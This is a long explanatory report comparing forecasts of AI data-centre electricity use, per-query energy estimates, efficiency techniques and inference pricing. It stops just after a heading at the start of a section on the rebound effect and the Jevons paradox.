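Economists start from income and prices. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026), a paper submitted to a workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR, adds an AI sector to GCAM, an established model of energy, the economy and climate. It calculates electricity use as:

electricity = amount of computation × electricity per unit of computation

In the paper's baseline, the use of computation rises by 2.5 percent when income rises by 1 percent (the income elasticity) and by 0.7 percent when the price falls by 1 percent (the price elasticity). Electricity per unit of computation stays fixed. US AI data centres then use about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050. The paper's calibration uses other near-term estimates, so its agreement with them on 2030 is not independent evidence.

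Varying the price elasticity between 0.2 and 1.2 changes electricity demand by at most 5 percent in either direction. Varying the income elasticity between 1.6 and 3.5 changes 2050 demand by −56 to +146 percent, giving a range of roughly 365 to 2,040 TWh. The paper concludes that demand responds weakly to price and strongly to income.

The small effect of changing the price elasticity comes from the scenario, so it cannot show that cheaper AI would leave demand unchanged. Elasticity affects use only when the price changes, and a baseline with fixed efficiency includes little that would change the price. If elasticity is constant, a 5 percent effect from shifting it by 0.5 means the price moved by only about 10 percent. If the price had fallen by 90 percent, elasticities of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.2 would have multiplied use by 1.6, 5 and 16.

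The model can represent the spread of a new technology only through income elasticity. In the baseline, demand grows by about 3.5 percent a year between 2030 and 2050. In the rapid-efficiency scenario, performance doubles every 2.34 years, a gain of about 34 percent a year, and electricity use falls to levels that the paper calls implausibly low. Yet leading chips have been improving at about that rate, and electricity use at AI-focused data centres still grew 50 percent in 2025. The model is more useful for showing which assumptions matter in the long run than for forecasting demand in 2030.

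### The forecasts side by side

| Region | Method | Source | Year | Energy | Power | Efficiency assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | server shipments | IEA | 2030 | about 950 TWh | – | enters through the number and power of servers |
| World | spending and construction | Goldman Sachs | 2030 | – | about 122 GW of capacity | slower gains than in the 2010s |
| US | chip and server shipments | Smith and colleagues | 2030 | 649 TWh (521–843) | 148 GW of grid connections | nearly constant power per new server after 2026 |
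| US | announced projects | EPRI | 2030 | 380–790 TWh | 45–94 GW, near average draw | may not fully offset growth |
| US, AI only | computing trends | EPRI and Epoch AI | 2030 | – | over 50 GW of capacity | steady gains, outpaced by computing |
| US, AI only | economic model | *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* | 2030 | about 420 TWh | – | fixed in the baseline |
| Texas, all users | grid companies' load data | ERCOT | 2032 | – | 368 GW at peak | none stated |

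### The case that forecasts are too high

Forecasters have overestimated computing's electricity use before. In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet already used about 8 percent of US electricity, and that the digital economy could take half of the grid's output within a decade. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Berkeley Lab checked each part of the estimate and found the internet figure about eight times too high. About 25 years later, US data centres used 4.7 percent of the country's electricity.

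Huber and Mills mainly overestimated electricity use at the time, by assuming too much power for too many devices. Researchers now have a much better view of current US use. EPRI puts it at 177 to 192 TWh in 2024, and the estimate of 192 TWh from Smith and colleagues is at the top of that range. An eightfold error in current use is no longer plausible, but forecasts could still get the growth rate wrong.

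Koomey still advises caution. *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (2025), which he wrote with Zachary Schmidt and Tanya Das, argues that speculative projects inflate the forecasts and that the technology changes too fast for projections more than a few years ahead to deserve much confidence. EPRI answers that construction schedules and three-to-five-year production outlooks for hardware make announcements a reasonable guide to 2030, though not beyond. This reasoning is stronger for buildings than for chips, because buyers order chips only six months to two years ahead. Smith and colleagues' estimate for 2024 also gives Koomey some support. It was at the low end of the laboratory's earlier range, mainly because sellers had shipped fewer GPUs than the laboratory had thought.

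In a July 2025 study for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group, the consultancy London Economics International calculated that the demand growth US utilities and grid operators expect by 2030 would require about 90 percent of the world's new chips, although the US accounts for less than half of chip demand. This is a strong objection to forecasts based on connection requests, but forecasts based on chip shipments already reflect the supply limit.

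The Berkeley Lab forecast is also hard to reconcile with the IEA's. Berkeley Lab's US increase of 457 TWh between 2024 and 2030 equals 86 percent of the 530 TWh that the IEA projected for the entire world. If the Berkeley Lab forecast were right for the United States and the IEA's for everywhere else, the world total in 2030 would be about 1,165 TWh, not far below the IEA's Lift-Off Case. That total counts some custom chips twice, because both forecasts include those installed outside the United States. The Berkeley Lab figure is probably somewhat high for the United States, and the IEA's somewhat low for the world.

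### The case that forecasts are too low

Recent revisions have mostly been upward. EPRI has raised its forecast by 60 percent since 2024, and BloombergNEF raised its forecast by 36 percent in seven months. The IEA, which relies on shipment data, raised its global figure only from about 945 to 950 TWh between April 2025 and April 2026. The largest increases came from organisations that follow announced projects, so part of the rise may reflect investors' enthusiasm more than equipment that will be running in 2030.

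Agents are a better reason to expect higher demand. Spencer and Singh report that video, reasoning and agent tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times as much electricity as a simple text answer, and a forecast based on 2025 orders may not allow for how fast such work is spreading. But shortages of memory, turbines and grid connections limit how many servers can be running by 2030. Operators can still use their existing servers more, since many agent jobs can wait for quiet hours, when inference servers would otherwise be nearly idle. Smith and colleagues' High Inference Energy scenario adds 133 TWh without any additional servers. This suggests that, up to 2030, such a forecast could understate the US total by perhaps a fifth, well short of a doubling. After 2030, when manufacturers have had time to expand, the IEA itself considers a higher path possible.

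Forecasts can also miss data centres that generate all their own electricity, because these need not appear in any grid queue. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas capacity by 2030. Because such plants need spare capacity, they could serve about 9 to 21 GW of demand, or at most 75 to 180 TWh a year. The omission affects only forecasts that start from grid data. Smith and colleagues count servers wherever their power comes from, and EPRI's totals include sites with their own generation. Many of the planned on-site plants also seem far from certain to be built, since satellite images showed that developers had begun clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the US projects that the IEA tracked.

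## How much energy a query uses and why it has fallen

Forecasters start from servers, buildings or budgets, whereas this section starts from a single query, meaning one message to a chatbot and its answer. Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have each published a figure for the electricity a query uses. All three are close to 0.3 watt-hours (Wh), enough to run a 10-watt bulb for just under two minutes. A watt-hour is a trillionth of a terawatt-hour. The figures cover different equipment and different kinds of typical query, so their agreement is partly luck.

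### The published figures

Google's measurement is the most complete. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the energy that machines used to serve Gemini, Google's AI assistant, and divided it by the number of prompts. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh. Of this, accelerators used 0.14 Wh, the ordinary processors and memory in the same servers used 0.06 Wh, idle machines kept in reserve for traffic peaks and breakdowns used 0.02 Wh, and cooling and power losses accounted for the other 0.02 Wh. The figure excludes training, outside networks and the user's own device.

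They also recalculated the figure in the narrower way usual in laboratory tests, counting only the accelerators and only the tenth of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt. The result was 0.10 Wh.

Google's published "median" energy per prompt is the average for one of its models. Google ranks its models by average energy per prompt and picks the one that serves the middle prompt. Long and short answers from the same model therefore count alike, and the figure can jump when the middle prompt moves from one model to another.

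Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh. Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, objects that the statement leaves out a good deal, including what equipment the figure covers and how OpenAI arrived at it. BGR's *How Much Energy Does Each ChatGPT Prompt Really Use?* notes that the figure could describe one model or several. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which outside laboratories estimated might use up to 8.6 times as much energy per query as GPT-4.

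Microsoft's researchers calculated their figure instead of measuring it. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, took open models, whose size and speed are public, and applied this formula:

energy per query (Wh) = PUE × server power (kW) × output tokens ÷ (3.6 × tokens per second)

Suppose a server with eight H100 chips draws 7 kW, about 70 percent of its maximum. Running Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, it might produce 2,000 tokens a second across all users. A 300-token answer then takes 0.15 seconds of server time. Multiplying 7 kW by 0.15 seconds and a PUE of 1.2, then dividing by 3.6 to convert kilowatt-seconds into watt-hours, gives 0.35 Wh.

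Oviedo and colleagues repeated the calculation 10,000 times, drawing the answer's length, the server's power and the PUE at random from realistic ranges. For three models with more than 200 billion parameters, the median was 0.31 Wh, and half of the results were between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. These figures come from the 2026 version of the study, while the 0.34 Wh that Spencer and Singh quote comes from an earlier version.

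Two public benchmarks directly measure the energy use of open models. ML.ENERGY imitates a commercial service by sending a server many requests at once. The AI Energy Score, from Hugging Face and Salesforce, aims to compare models on equal terms by having the server handle one request at a time. For Llama 3.1 70B, a smaller Meta model, ML.ENERGY reports 0.04 Wh per query and the AI Energy Score reports 1.72 Wh.

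Neither Google nor OpenAI has replaced its 2025 figure. In 2026 Google still cited its comparison of May 2024 with May 2025, noting that new models and changing user behaviour will alter the result. The newest outside estimate is higher. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a July 2026 Epoch AI guide, Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

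| Figure | Wh per query | Kind of number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini, May 2025 | 0.24 | average of the model that serves the middle prompt | servers, idle reserve, cooling and power losses |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT, June 2025 | 0.34 | average | not stated |
| Oviedo and colleagues, three large open models | 0.31 | median of simulated queries | busy servers, cooling and power losses |
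| ML.ENERGY, Llama 3.1 405B | 0.21 | median of measured queries | GPUs only |
| AI Energy Score, Llama 3.1 70B | 1.72 | average of 1,000 queries | GPUs only, one request at a time |
| Ostrovsky, free chatbot, July 2026 | 0.6 | estimate for a 100-word message | running the model and a share of its development |

### Why the figures are hard to compare

Mytton argues in *Energy use of AI inference* (2026) that figures for energy per query are hard to compare because they differ in what they include, what work they cover, and whether they are for a median, an average or a representative case.

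Differences in which equipment the estimates count are the easiest to correct. Google's full figure is about 1.7 times the energy its accelerators alone use. Applying that ratio to ML.ENERGY's 0.21 Wh for Llama 3.1 405B gives about 0.36 Wh. Oviedo and colleagues calculated 0.39 Wh for the same model from different data, so the two methods agree well once they cover the same equipment.

The AI Energy Score needs a larger correction because it tests models one request at a time, which no large commercial service does. Oviedo and colleagues conclude that such tests overstate the energy of a commercial query by 4 to 20 times. They find the same fault in the IEA's 2025 estimates for two open models. Such benchmarks are still useful for ranking models.

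The choice between a median and an average matters most when estimating total demand. Most answers are short and a few are very long, so the average is well above the median. In the Microsoft study, a billion ordinary queries use 0.73 GWh, an average of 0.73 Wh each, while the median is 0.31 Wh. Part of the gap arises because the average includes an extra 31 percent for quiet hours, spare machines and networking. Without it, the average is still about 0.56 Wh. If one query in ten needs a long answer, typically 5,000 tokens, the total rises to 1.7 GWh, or 1.7 Wh per query, but the median barely changes.

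A small share of prompts, those with very long texts or on little-used models, uses a disproportionate share of the energy, so Elsworth and colleagues chose the median to describe a typical user. Multiplying that median, 0.24 Wh, by the number of Gemini prompts would therefore understate Google's total.

Even after these corrections, the energy a query uses depends on the length of the input and the answer. Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, put the energy of an output token at 0.0001 to 0.002 Wh, depending mainly on the size of the model. An answer of 300 tokens, or about 225 words, would then use 0.03 to 0.6 Wh. Oviedo and colleagues assume 500 input tokens and expect a query with 100,000 to use much more energy.

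### Producing the same answer with less electricity

A model first processes the whole prompt in one step, called prefill, and then generates the answer one token at a time, called decoding. For each new token, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again. This often takes longer than the arithmetic, and the chip draws power while it waits. Several of the most effective techniques for saving energy shorten this wait or spread it over more users.

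Batching spreads the energy used to fetch a model's parameters over more users. Each time the server fetches the parameters, it computes the next token for many requests at once. Energy per answer falls steeply until the chip runs short of memory or computing capacity. A larger batch also makes each user wait longer, so operators limit its size. Microsoft compares a large service to a big airline, which can rearrange its flights to fill the seats, while a small carrier often flies half-empty planes.

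To choose the next token, a model relates it to every earlier token in the conversation. A key-value cache stores the intermediate results for those earlier tokens, so the chip computes them once rather than at every step. The cache takes up scarce memory, and much recent work compresses it or shares it between machines. In tests, these methods raised speed or throughput by 2 to 15 times.

In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one step. Each correct guess saves a full step of the large model. Because the large model can reject any guess, answer quality does not suffer. Oviedo and colleagues cite speed gains of two to three times. Operators can get a further gain of 1.4 to 2.3 times by running prefill and decoding on separate accelerators, since prefill needs mostly arithmetic and decoding needs mostly fast memory.

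Quantisation stores a model's parameters with less precision. Using 8 bits instead of 16, for example, halves the data the chip must fetch, and each multiplication uses less energy. On H100 chips, quantisation produces 1.4 to 2.4 times as many tokens per second, though rounding the parameters can slightly change the answers. Newer chips can work with even fewer bits, which might bring a further gain of 1.5 to 3 times if quality holds.

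Generating more tokens per second saves energy only if the server's power does not rise in proportion. When Oviedo and colleagues let power increase with speed, their median energy estimate rose by 3 percent for ordinary queries and 20 percent for long ones. These increases are small because a busy server already draws much of its maximum power.

Newer chips do more work with the same electricity because they have smaller transistors, faster memory close to the processor and circuits designed for low-precision arithmetic. Headline comparisons tend to exaggerate the saving because newer chips also draw more power. Nvidia's Blackwell chip produces 2.8 to 3.4 times as many tokens as an H100, but its computing per watt is only 47 to 82 percent higher. At the average annual gain of 30 to 40 percent that Spencer and Singh report for leading chips, hardware alone would take 10 to 13 years to match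 the 33-fold cut in energy per query that Google achieved in one year.

Improving a data centre building saves less electricity when the building is already efficient. Moving a workload from a site with a PUE of 1.6 to one with 1.2 cuts its total electricity use by a quarter. Google's data centres already average 1.09, so eliminating the remaining overhead would save only about 8 percent. Google saved more by keeping its servers busy, moving models between them as demand shifts. Better utilisation cut energy per prompt by a factor of 1.4 in the year to May 2025.

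### Savings that come from a different model

Other savings come from switching to a different model, which also changes the answer. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into groups, called experts, and uses only a few groups for each token. According to Elsworth and colleagues, this reduces computation and data transfer by a factor of 10 to 100. In the Microsoft study, Mistral's mixture-of-experts model Mixtral 8x22B uses about 0.06 Wh per query, compared with 0.09 Wh for Llama 3.1 70B, which has fewer parameters but uses all of them for every token.

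Developers also make small models by distillation, training them on the outputs of a larger one. Google makes its Gemini Flash models this way. Distillation has cut energy use by a factor of 5 to 10, partly because a small model leaves room in memory for larger batches. Some distilled models match conventional models three to five times their size, though not on every task. A service can limit the loss of quality by routing easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one. In one test, routing kept 97 percent of the quality for a quarter to a half of the cost.

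Google's 33-fold reduction came mainly from model improvements, to which Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23. They attribute a further factor of 1.4 to utilisation. Together these give a factor of 32, which leaves almost nothing for new chips or cooling over that year. The factor of 23 includes both changes that preserve the answer, such as more efficient arithmetic, and the move to smaller models, and Google has not separated them. According to Google's *Our approach to energy innovation and AI’s environmental footprint*, the quality of the responses rose over the same period. If so, the energy needed for an answer of fixed quality fell more than 33-fold.

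Google's starting point was unusually high, though. A 33-fold fall to 0.24 Wh implies about 8 Wh per prompt in May 2024, while Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* puts a typical query to GPT-4o, released that same month, at roughly 0.3 Wh. Google was probably serving its median prompt with a large model or on underused machines, and a company that starts from 0.3 Wh has much less room to cut.

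Part of the apparent fall in energy per query comes from correcting an earlier overestimate. For two years the common estimate for a ChatGPT query was 3 Wh, ten times Epoch AI's figure. Epoch AI attributes the difference partly to better models and chips, and partly to the older estimate assuming far too many tokens.

According to the IEA, energy use per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. Google's result supports that pace for one product in one year, but energy use appears to have fallen more slowly for the AI people actually use. If half of Ostrovsky's 0.6 Wh is development energy, in line with OpenAI's even split of computing spending in 2025, running the model takes about 0.3 Wh, the same as Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o a year earlier. A tenfold annual fall would have reduced it to about 0.03 Wh. Ostrovsky attributes the difference to growth in model size, which has outweighed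 the efficiency savings. The energy needed to produce the same answer can therefore fall quickly while the energy for a typical answer hardly changes.

Longer answers can sharply increase energy use even when the model stays the same. Spencer and Singh give AI Energy Score results for a 70-billion-parameter model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. With reasoning off, the GPUs used about 0.05 Wh per query. With it on, they used about 7.6 Wh, roughly 150 times as much. Developers can shorten the reasoning, by up to 40 percent in some tests, with little loss of accuracy. However, Spencer and Singh observe that competition and users' expectations push companies towards more powerful models than a task requires.

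Oviedo and colleagues estimate that techniques already in use or close to it could cut energy per query by another factor of 8 to 20. Their examples multiply a gain of 1.5 to 2 from hardware and buildings, 2 to 2.5 from serving, and 2.5 to 4 from models. The hardware, building and serving gains together give a factor of 3 to 5 and, apart from some routing, leave the answer essentially unchanged. The model gains depend on smaller or redesigned models performing as well as those they replace.

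### What 10 billion queries a day would use

Per-query figures can be used to estimate how much of the sector's electricity use chatbots could account for. Spencer and Singh assume 10 billion queries a day, four times what ChatGPT handled in mid-2025. They also assume 1 Wh per query, about three times the published figures, to cover some heavier use.

10 billion queries × 1 Wh = 10 GWh a day

10 GWh × 365 days = about 3.6 TWh a year

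That is about 0.75 percent of what all data centres used in 2025. The share stays small if the assumed 1 Wh per query is changed. If one query in ten produces a long answer, the Microsoft study's average is 1.7 Wh, which gives about 6 TWh, or little more than 1 percent. If all queries are ordinary and the efficiency gains that Oviedo and colleagues consider conservative are achieved, the total is 1.2 TWh.

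Using 3.6 TWh over a year means an average draw of about 0.4 GW. OpenAI alone had 1.9 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2025. At Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh per prompt, ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily prompts would have needed an average of about 0.035 GW, or 6 percent of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2024. Training, spare capacity and service to business customers account for some of the rest.

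Inference probably used 80 to 100 TWh in 2025. At 1 Wh per query, that would be about 250 billion queries a day, or 30 for every person on Earth.

Counting tokens instead of queries narrows the gap but does not close it. Litowitz and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI models processed 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day in 2025. At their mid-range value of 0.0005 Wh per token, that is 2 to 18 TWh a year. The upper end is probably too high for text, because many of those were input tokens, which take less energy than output tokens.

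Spencer and Singh ask what the tens of gigawatts of planned capacity are for. They suggest training, images and video, agents, and business uses that do not appear in public usage figures. Video alone could use a large amount. If a clip took 1,000 times as much energy as a 0.3 Wh answer, which is within their range, 100 million clips a day would use about 11 TWh a year, three times as much as the 10 billion queries.

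Oviedo and colleagues draw a different conclusion from similar numbers. They argue that inference energy use is manageable and that the greatest strain on power grids comes from training, the speed of adoption and the concentration of new sites. Their calculation covers only text, leaving out image and video generation and the extra work that agents do when they call other software. It therefore shows that chatbot answers are a small load, but not that inference as a whole is.

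## Why the price of inference falls and what that has to do with energy

The "cost" of inference can mean four things. Electricity per token is the energy a provider's equipment uses to process one token. The provider's total cost per token includes electricity, chips, buildings and staff. The list price is what a developer charges its customers, usually in dollars per million tokens. The capability-adjusted price is the lowest price at which a buyer can get a fixed level of performance from any model.

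The capability-adjusted price has fallen much faster than the others. It doesn't measure energy use, though people often quote it as if it did. A provider can cut its price without saving any electricity, and vice versa.

Developers charge separately for input and output tokens. Output tokens typically cost about three times as much because they take more chip time. Researchers often compare models using a blended price based on three input tokens for every output token.

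### The price of a fixed level of performance

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) tracked several hundred models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to competing providers. They ranked the models by an index that combines eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, and recorded the lowest input price available at each level. For models in the class of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, that price fell 1,000-fold in two years, or about 32-fold a year. The 2026 journal version, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, also gives a roughly thousandfold fall.

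Epoch AI used six benchmarks to measure how fast the price of a given level of AI performance falls. For each benchmark, it took the cheapest models that matched a past milestone and fitted a constant yearly rate of decline to their prices. The rates ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. One milestone was GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions. In March 2023, a model with that score cost a blended $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, scored higher for $0.12, over 300 times less.

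*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a much slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and late 2025. It measured the cost of running a benchmark instead of the price per token, multiplying the tokens each model used by the prices at the time. This matters for reasoning models, which Epoch AI left out, because they write out long workings and so can be cheap per token but expensive per answer.

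Token counts explain only part of the gap. When Epoch AI repeated six of its estimates with the number of tokens included, the largest change was from 400-fold to 200-fold a year. Sample size probably matters more. Epoch AI used 36 distinct prices across all its benchmarks, and some of its trend lines may run through only four points, so a single very cheap model can make a line much steeper. Gundlach and colleagues had 138 prices for 93 models on the science questions alone.

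The 5- to 10-fold range is therefore the better guide to how much the cost of a completed task has fallen. OpenAI's more recent *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* (2026) gives a somewhat higher figure. It puts the cost per task of the small Luna model at about 6 percent of what comparable models cost a year earlier, a 17-fold fall. OpenAI sells Luna and made this comparison on the day it cut the model's price by 80 percent.

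All these averages combine very different rates of decline for hard and easy work. On the science questions, the price of reaching the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. The price of performance that was recently the best available falls very quickly at first, then more slowly. Benchmarks may also overstate the ability of small models, because developers sometimes train on similar questions. The price of doing real work to a fixed standard has therefore probably fallen more slowly than the price of a fixed score.

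### What buyers pay

Most customers moved to better models rather than keep buying GPT-4-class answers at a thousandth of the old price. On OpenRouter, the average price paid, weighted by token volume, stayed near $1 per million input tokens throughout 2025 and moved between about $2 and $4 per million output tokens. Over the same year, the median index score of the models that processed those tokens rose from 0.30 to 0.44. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the cost of running a benchmark on a typical new model likewise stayed flat or rose.

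OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, and about half their recent use is programming, so they may be more eager than other buyers to use better models. The averages also leave out the now large discounts for cached input, which is text the provider has already processed and stored. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a page on its most capable general model for technical work, lists a million cached input tokens at $0.20 instead of $8. If an agent rereads a long file at every step and 90 percent of its input is cached, its input would cost an average of about $0.98 per million tokens, about an eighth of the list price.

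In 2026 the list prices of top models rose. The table shows input / output prices in dollars per million tokens, from the developers' pages.

| Developer | Model for comparison | Price | Newer or higher-tier model | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, top model | GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 / 20 | GPT-6 Astra | 10 / 50 |
| Anthropic, top model | Opus 5 | 5 / 25 | Fable 5.1 | 10 / 50 |
| Google, top model | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 / 12 | Gemini 4 Argon | 4 / 20 |
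| OpenAI, small model | Luna at launch | 1 / 6 | Luna from 30 July 2026 | 0.20 / 1.20 |
| Google, small model | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.25 / 1.50 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.30 / 2.50 |

The OpenAI figures come from OpenAI's price table and its July announcement, and Luna's launch price is calculated from the 80 percent cut. The Anthropic figures come from Anthropic's *Pricing*, and the Google figures from Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*.

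The rise started from a low base. The blended price was $37.50 for GPT-4 in 2023 and $4.38 for GPT-4o in August 2024, and it is $20 for GPT-6 Astra. The rise has also begun to reverse. Fable 5.2 costs 20 percent less than Fable 5.1, and OpenAI's mid-range GPT-6 Sol costs half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. Deep cuts on small models were more OpenAI's policy than a general trend, since Google's cheapest models became slightly more expensive.

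*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that the prices of cheap models have halved every 1.1 years since 2020, while those of flagship models follow no clear trend. Du sorts models into tiers by price, so a flagship that gets much cheaper moves to a lower tier, which makes the flagship trend look flatter than it was. The flagship finding still fits developers' price lists, where the top price has fallen and then risen again.

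### Where the money goes

Electricity is a small part of a provider's inference costs. Developers that rent chips by the hour pay a price that includes power, so their accounts may not list electricity separately. Construction costs give a workable estimate of electricity's share.

Electricity makes up about 5 percent of the yearly cost of equipment, buildings and power for an advanced AI data centre in the following calculation. It uses a construction and equipment cost of $45,000 per kilowatt of capacity, the middle of the IEA's range, and illustrative assumptions for the rest. Three quarters of that pays for servers and networks that last five years, at $6,750 a year. The remaining quarter pays for buildings, cooling and power equipment that last 15 years, at $750 a year. If each kilowatt of capacity draws 0.6 kilowatts on average, as in the worked example of the IEA's method, it uses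 about 5,260 kilowatt-hours a year. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs $420 a year, out of a total of $7,920.

The share would rise to 8 percent if electricity cost 12 cents, or to about 8.5 percent if it stayed at 8 cents but the servers ran at full power all year. Including interest on the money invested would lower the share.

The provider's customers also pay for its other expenses and its profit. At Anthropic's reported gross margin of 40 percent for 2025, 60 cents of each dollar of revenue went on delivering the service. If all 60 cents paid for computing, a dollar of revenue divides like this:

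| Item | Cents per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networks | 51 |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | 6 |
| Electricity | 3 |
| Gross margin, which pays for most staff, research and any profit | 40 |

The true electricity figure is probably lower, because the first 60 cents also covers the margin and staff pay of the cloud company that rents chips to the developer.

Energy per token provides a separate check on electricity's share of revenue. Litowitz and colleagues' mid-range value of 0.0005 Wh per output token is 0.5 kWh per million tokens, which costs 4 cents. That is 0.4 percent of GPT-6 Sol's output price of $10 and about 3 percent of Luna's $1.20. Luna is a small model that probably uses less energy than the mid-range value, so its share should be lower. These shares omit the electricity used by idle machines, but by both methods electricity costs a few cents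 or less per dollar of revenue.

### Which savings reach the price

How much an efficiency gain lowers the price depends on whether it saves only electricity or also frees the chips. Each row of the next table starts from the dollar above and changes one thing. The provider is assumed to keep a 40 percent margin, except where the margin is what changes.

| Change | New price | Electricity per token |
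|---|---|---|
| Each server uses half the electricity and produces as many tokens | $0.97 | halves |
| Each server produces twice as many tokens with the same power | $0.50 | halves |
| Chips cost half as much for the same speed and power | $0.57 | unchanged |
| Gross margin falls from 40 to 20 percent | $0.75 | unchanged |

The changes in the first two rows save the same amount of electricity, but the first lowers the price by 3 percent and the second by 50 percent. Better cooling, like the change in the first row, has little effect on the price. Even moving from a PUE of 1.6 to 1.2, which saves a quarter of the electricity, would lower the price by only about 1 percent.

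Most of the techniques that have cut energy per query belong with the second row. Batching, speculative decoding, quantisation and mixture-of-experts designs all let a chip produce more tokens per hour. Du gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, and so needs about 18 times less computation per token than if it used them all. These techniques do save electricity, but they lower the price mainly because the provider needs fewer chips.

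The prices AI developers charge for speed also reflect chip time. OpenAI charges twice the standard price to run GPT-5.6 Sol up to 2.5 times faster, with no change in the answers. One likely reason is that faster service puts fewer users in each batch, so each user takes up more of the server. Google charges $0.75 per million input tokens for its Gemini 4 Hydrogen model if the work can wait, and $2.70 if it needs priority. Smaller batches also use more electricity per token, but electricity costs only a few cents per dollar, too little to explain a 3.6-fold price difference.

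Margins are harder to observe, but there is good evidence that they matter. DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in early 2025 at $0.55 per million input tokens, when OpenAI's o1 cost $15. Du argues that the gap reflects market power, since no company could profitably sell reasoning at $0.55 if it were inherently expensive. This assumes that DeepSeek made a profit at that price and that the two models needed similar computing, but Du establishes neither. Demirer and colleagues provide firmer evidence. They found that providers running the same open-weight model, which anyone can download, often charge very different prices. Faster providers charge more, but the researchers thought differences in service could not fully explain the spread.

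Luna's 80 percent price cut in July 2026 is the clearest case of a price falling much further than costs. OpenAI said better software on its chips cut the cost of serving the model by 20 percent, and further experiments made token generation over 15 percent more efficient. If both gains applied fully to Luna and did not overlap, its cost per token would have fallen by about 30 percent. Passing that on would have cut the output price from $6 to about $4.20, but OpenAI cut it to $1.20.

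OpenAI attributes the cut in Luna's price to years of improvements, but it already had most of those improvements when it set the launch price three weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) points to pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. A smaller margin, or a launch price set well above cost, probably accounts for most of the cut. The 20 percent cut to the mid-range Terra model, by contrast, is no larger than the reported cost savings.

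Prices can also rise with no change in energy use. Google sold Gemini 4 Argon at half price, through credits, until the end of November 2026. Its price doubled on 1 December, but that doesn't imply that the model began to use more electricity. When a closed model becomes cheaper to run, its developer may keep the saving until it releases the next model, because developers of closed models seldom change a price after launch. On OpenRouter, weighted by use, closed models changed price in 0.9 percent of weeks, compared with 10.5 percent for open models.

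Electricity savings barely affect the price, except where a site cannot get a larger grid connection and electricity limits how many chips it can run. A 100-megawatt site that improves its PUE from 1.2 to 1.1 can power 9 percent more servers, and the extra tokens they produce are worth far more than the electricity bill. The site still draws 100 megawatts. This situation is probably common, since grid connections take years in many places, and it gives operators a strong reason to use the saved electricity for more computing.

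### How much of the price fall is energy

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the effects of technical progress and competition on prices. They assumed that providers of open-weight models charge little more than the cost of computing because they compete on the same product. After removing the fall in hardware prices from the price trend for those models, they found a gain of about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. Better algorithms need less computation for a given result, so they should cut electricity use by a similar factor. Combining this with the 30 to 40 percent annual improvement in chips' performance per watt gives a roughly fourfold annual fall in electricity use for a fixed level of performance.

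The rate of improvement that Gundlach and colleagues estimate may be too fast. They compare it with experiments that kept the hardware fixed and found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency, but that gain covers 2023 to 2025, so it is only about 1.8-fold a year. With better chips included, electricity for a fixed level of performance would fall about 2.4-fold a year. Both figures are well below the IEA's estimate that energy per AI task falls at least tenfold a year.

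| Type of cost | Approximate yearly fall |
|---|---|
| Electricity for a fixed level of performance | 2.4- to 4-fold |
| Provider's total cost for a fixed level of performance | somewhat over 3-fold, if open-weight prices track costs |
| List price of the top models | no steady trend |
| Capability-adjusted price, whole task | 5- to 10-fold |
| Capability-adjusted price, per token | about 30- to 50-fold |

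Over two years, the price of a finished task would fall 25- to 100-fold, and the electricity it needs would fall about 6- to 16-fold. Cheaper chips and smaller margins would account for much of the difference. Using the thousandfold fall in price per token that Demirer and colleagues report to measure the energy saving would therefore overstate it by a factor of at least 60. Users respond to lower prices by using more AI, but how much electricity that extra use takes depends on the electricity needed per task.

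## What the rebound effect is and when it exceeds 100 percent

An efficiency gain that makes a service cheaper leads people to use more of it. Rebound is the share of the possible energy saving that this extra use cancels. If a gain could have saved 100 TWh and saves only 70 TWh, the rebound is 30 percent. At 100 percent the gain saves nothing, and above 100 percent it raises total energy use, which economists call backfire or the Jevons paradox. They worked out when this happens by studying coal, cars and home heating, long before AI inference was sold commercially.

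### Jevons and the coal supply

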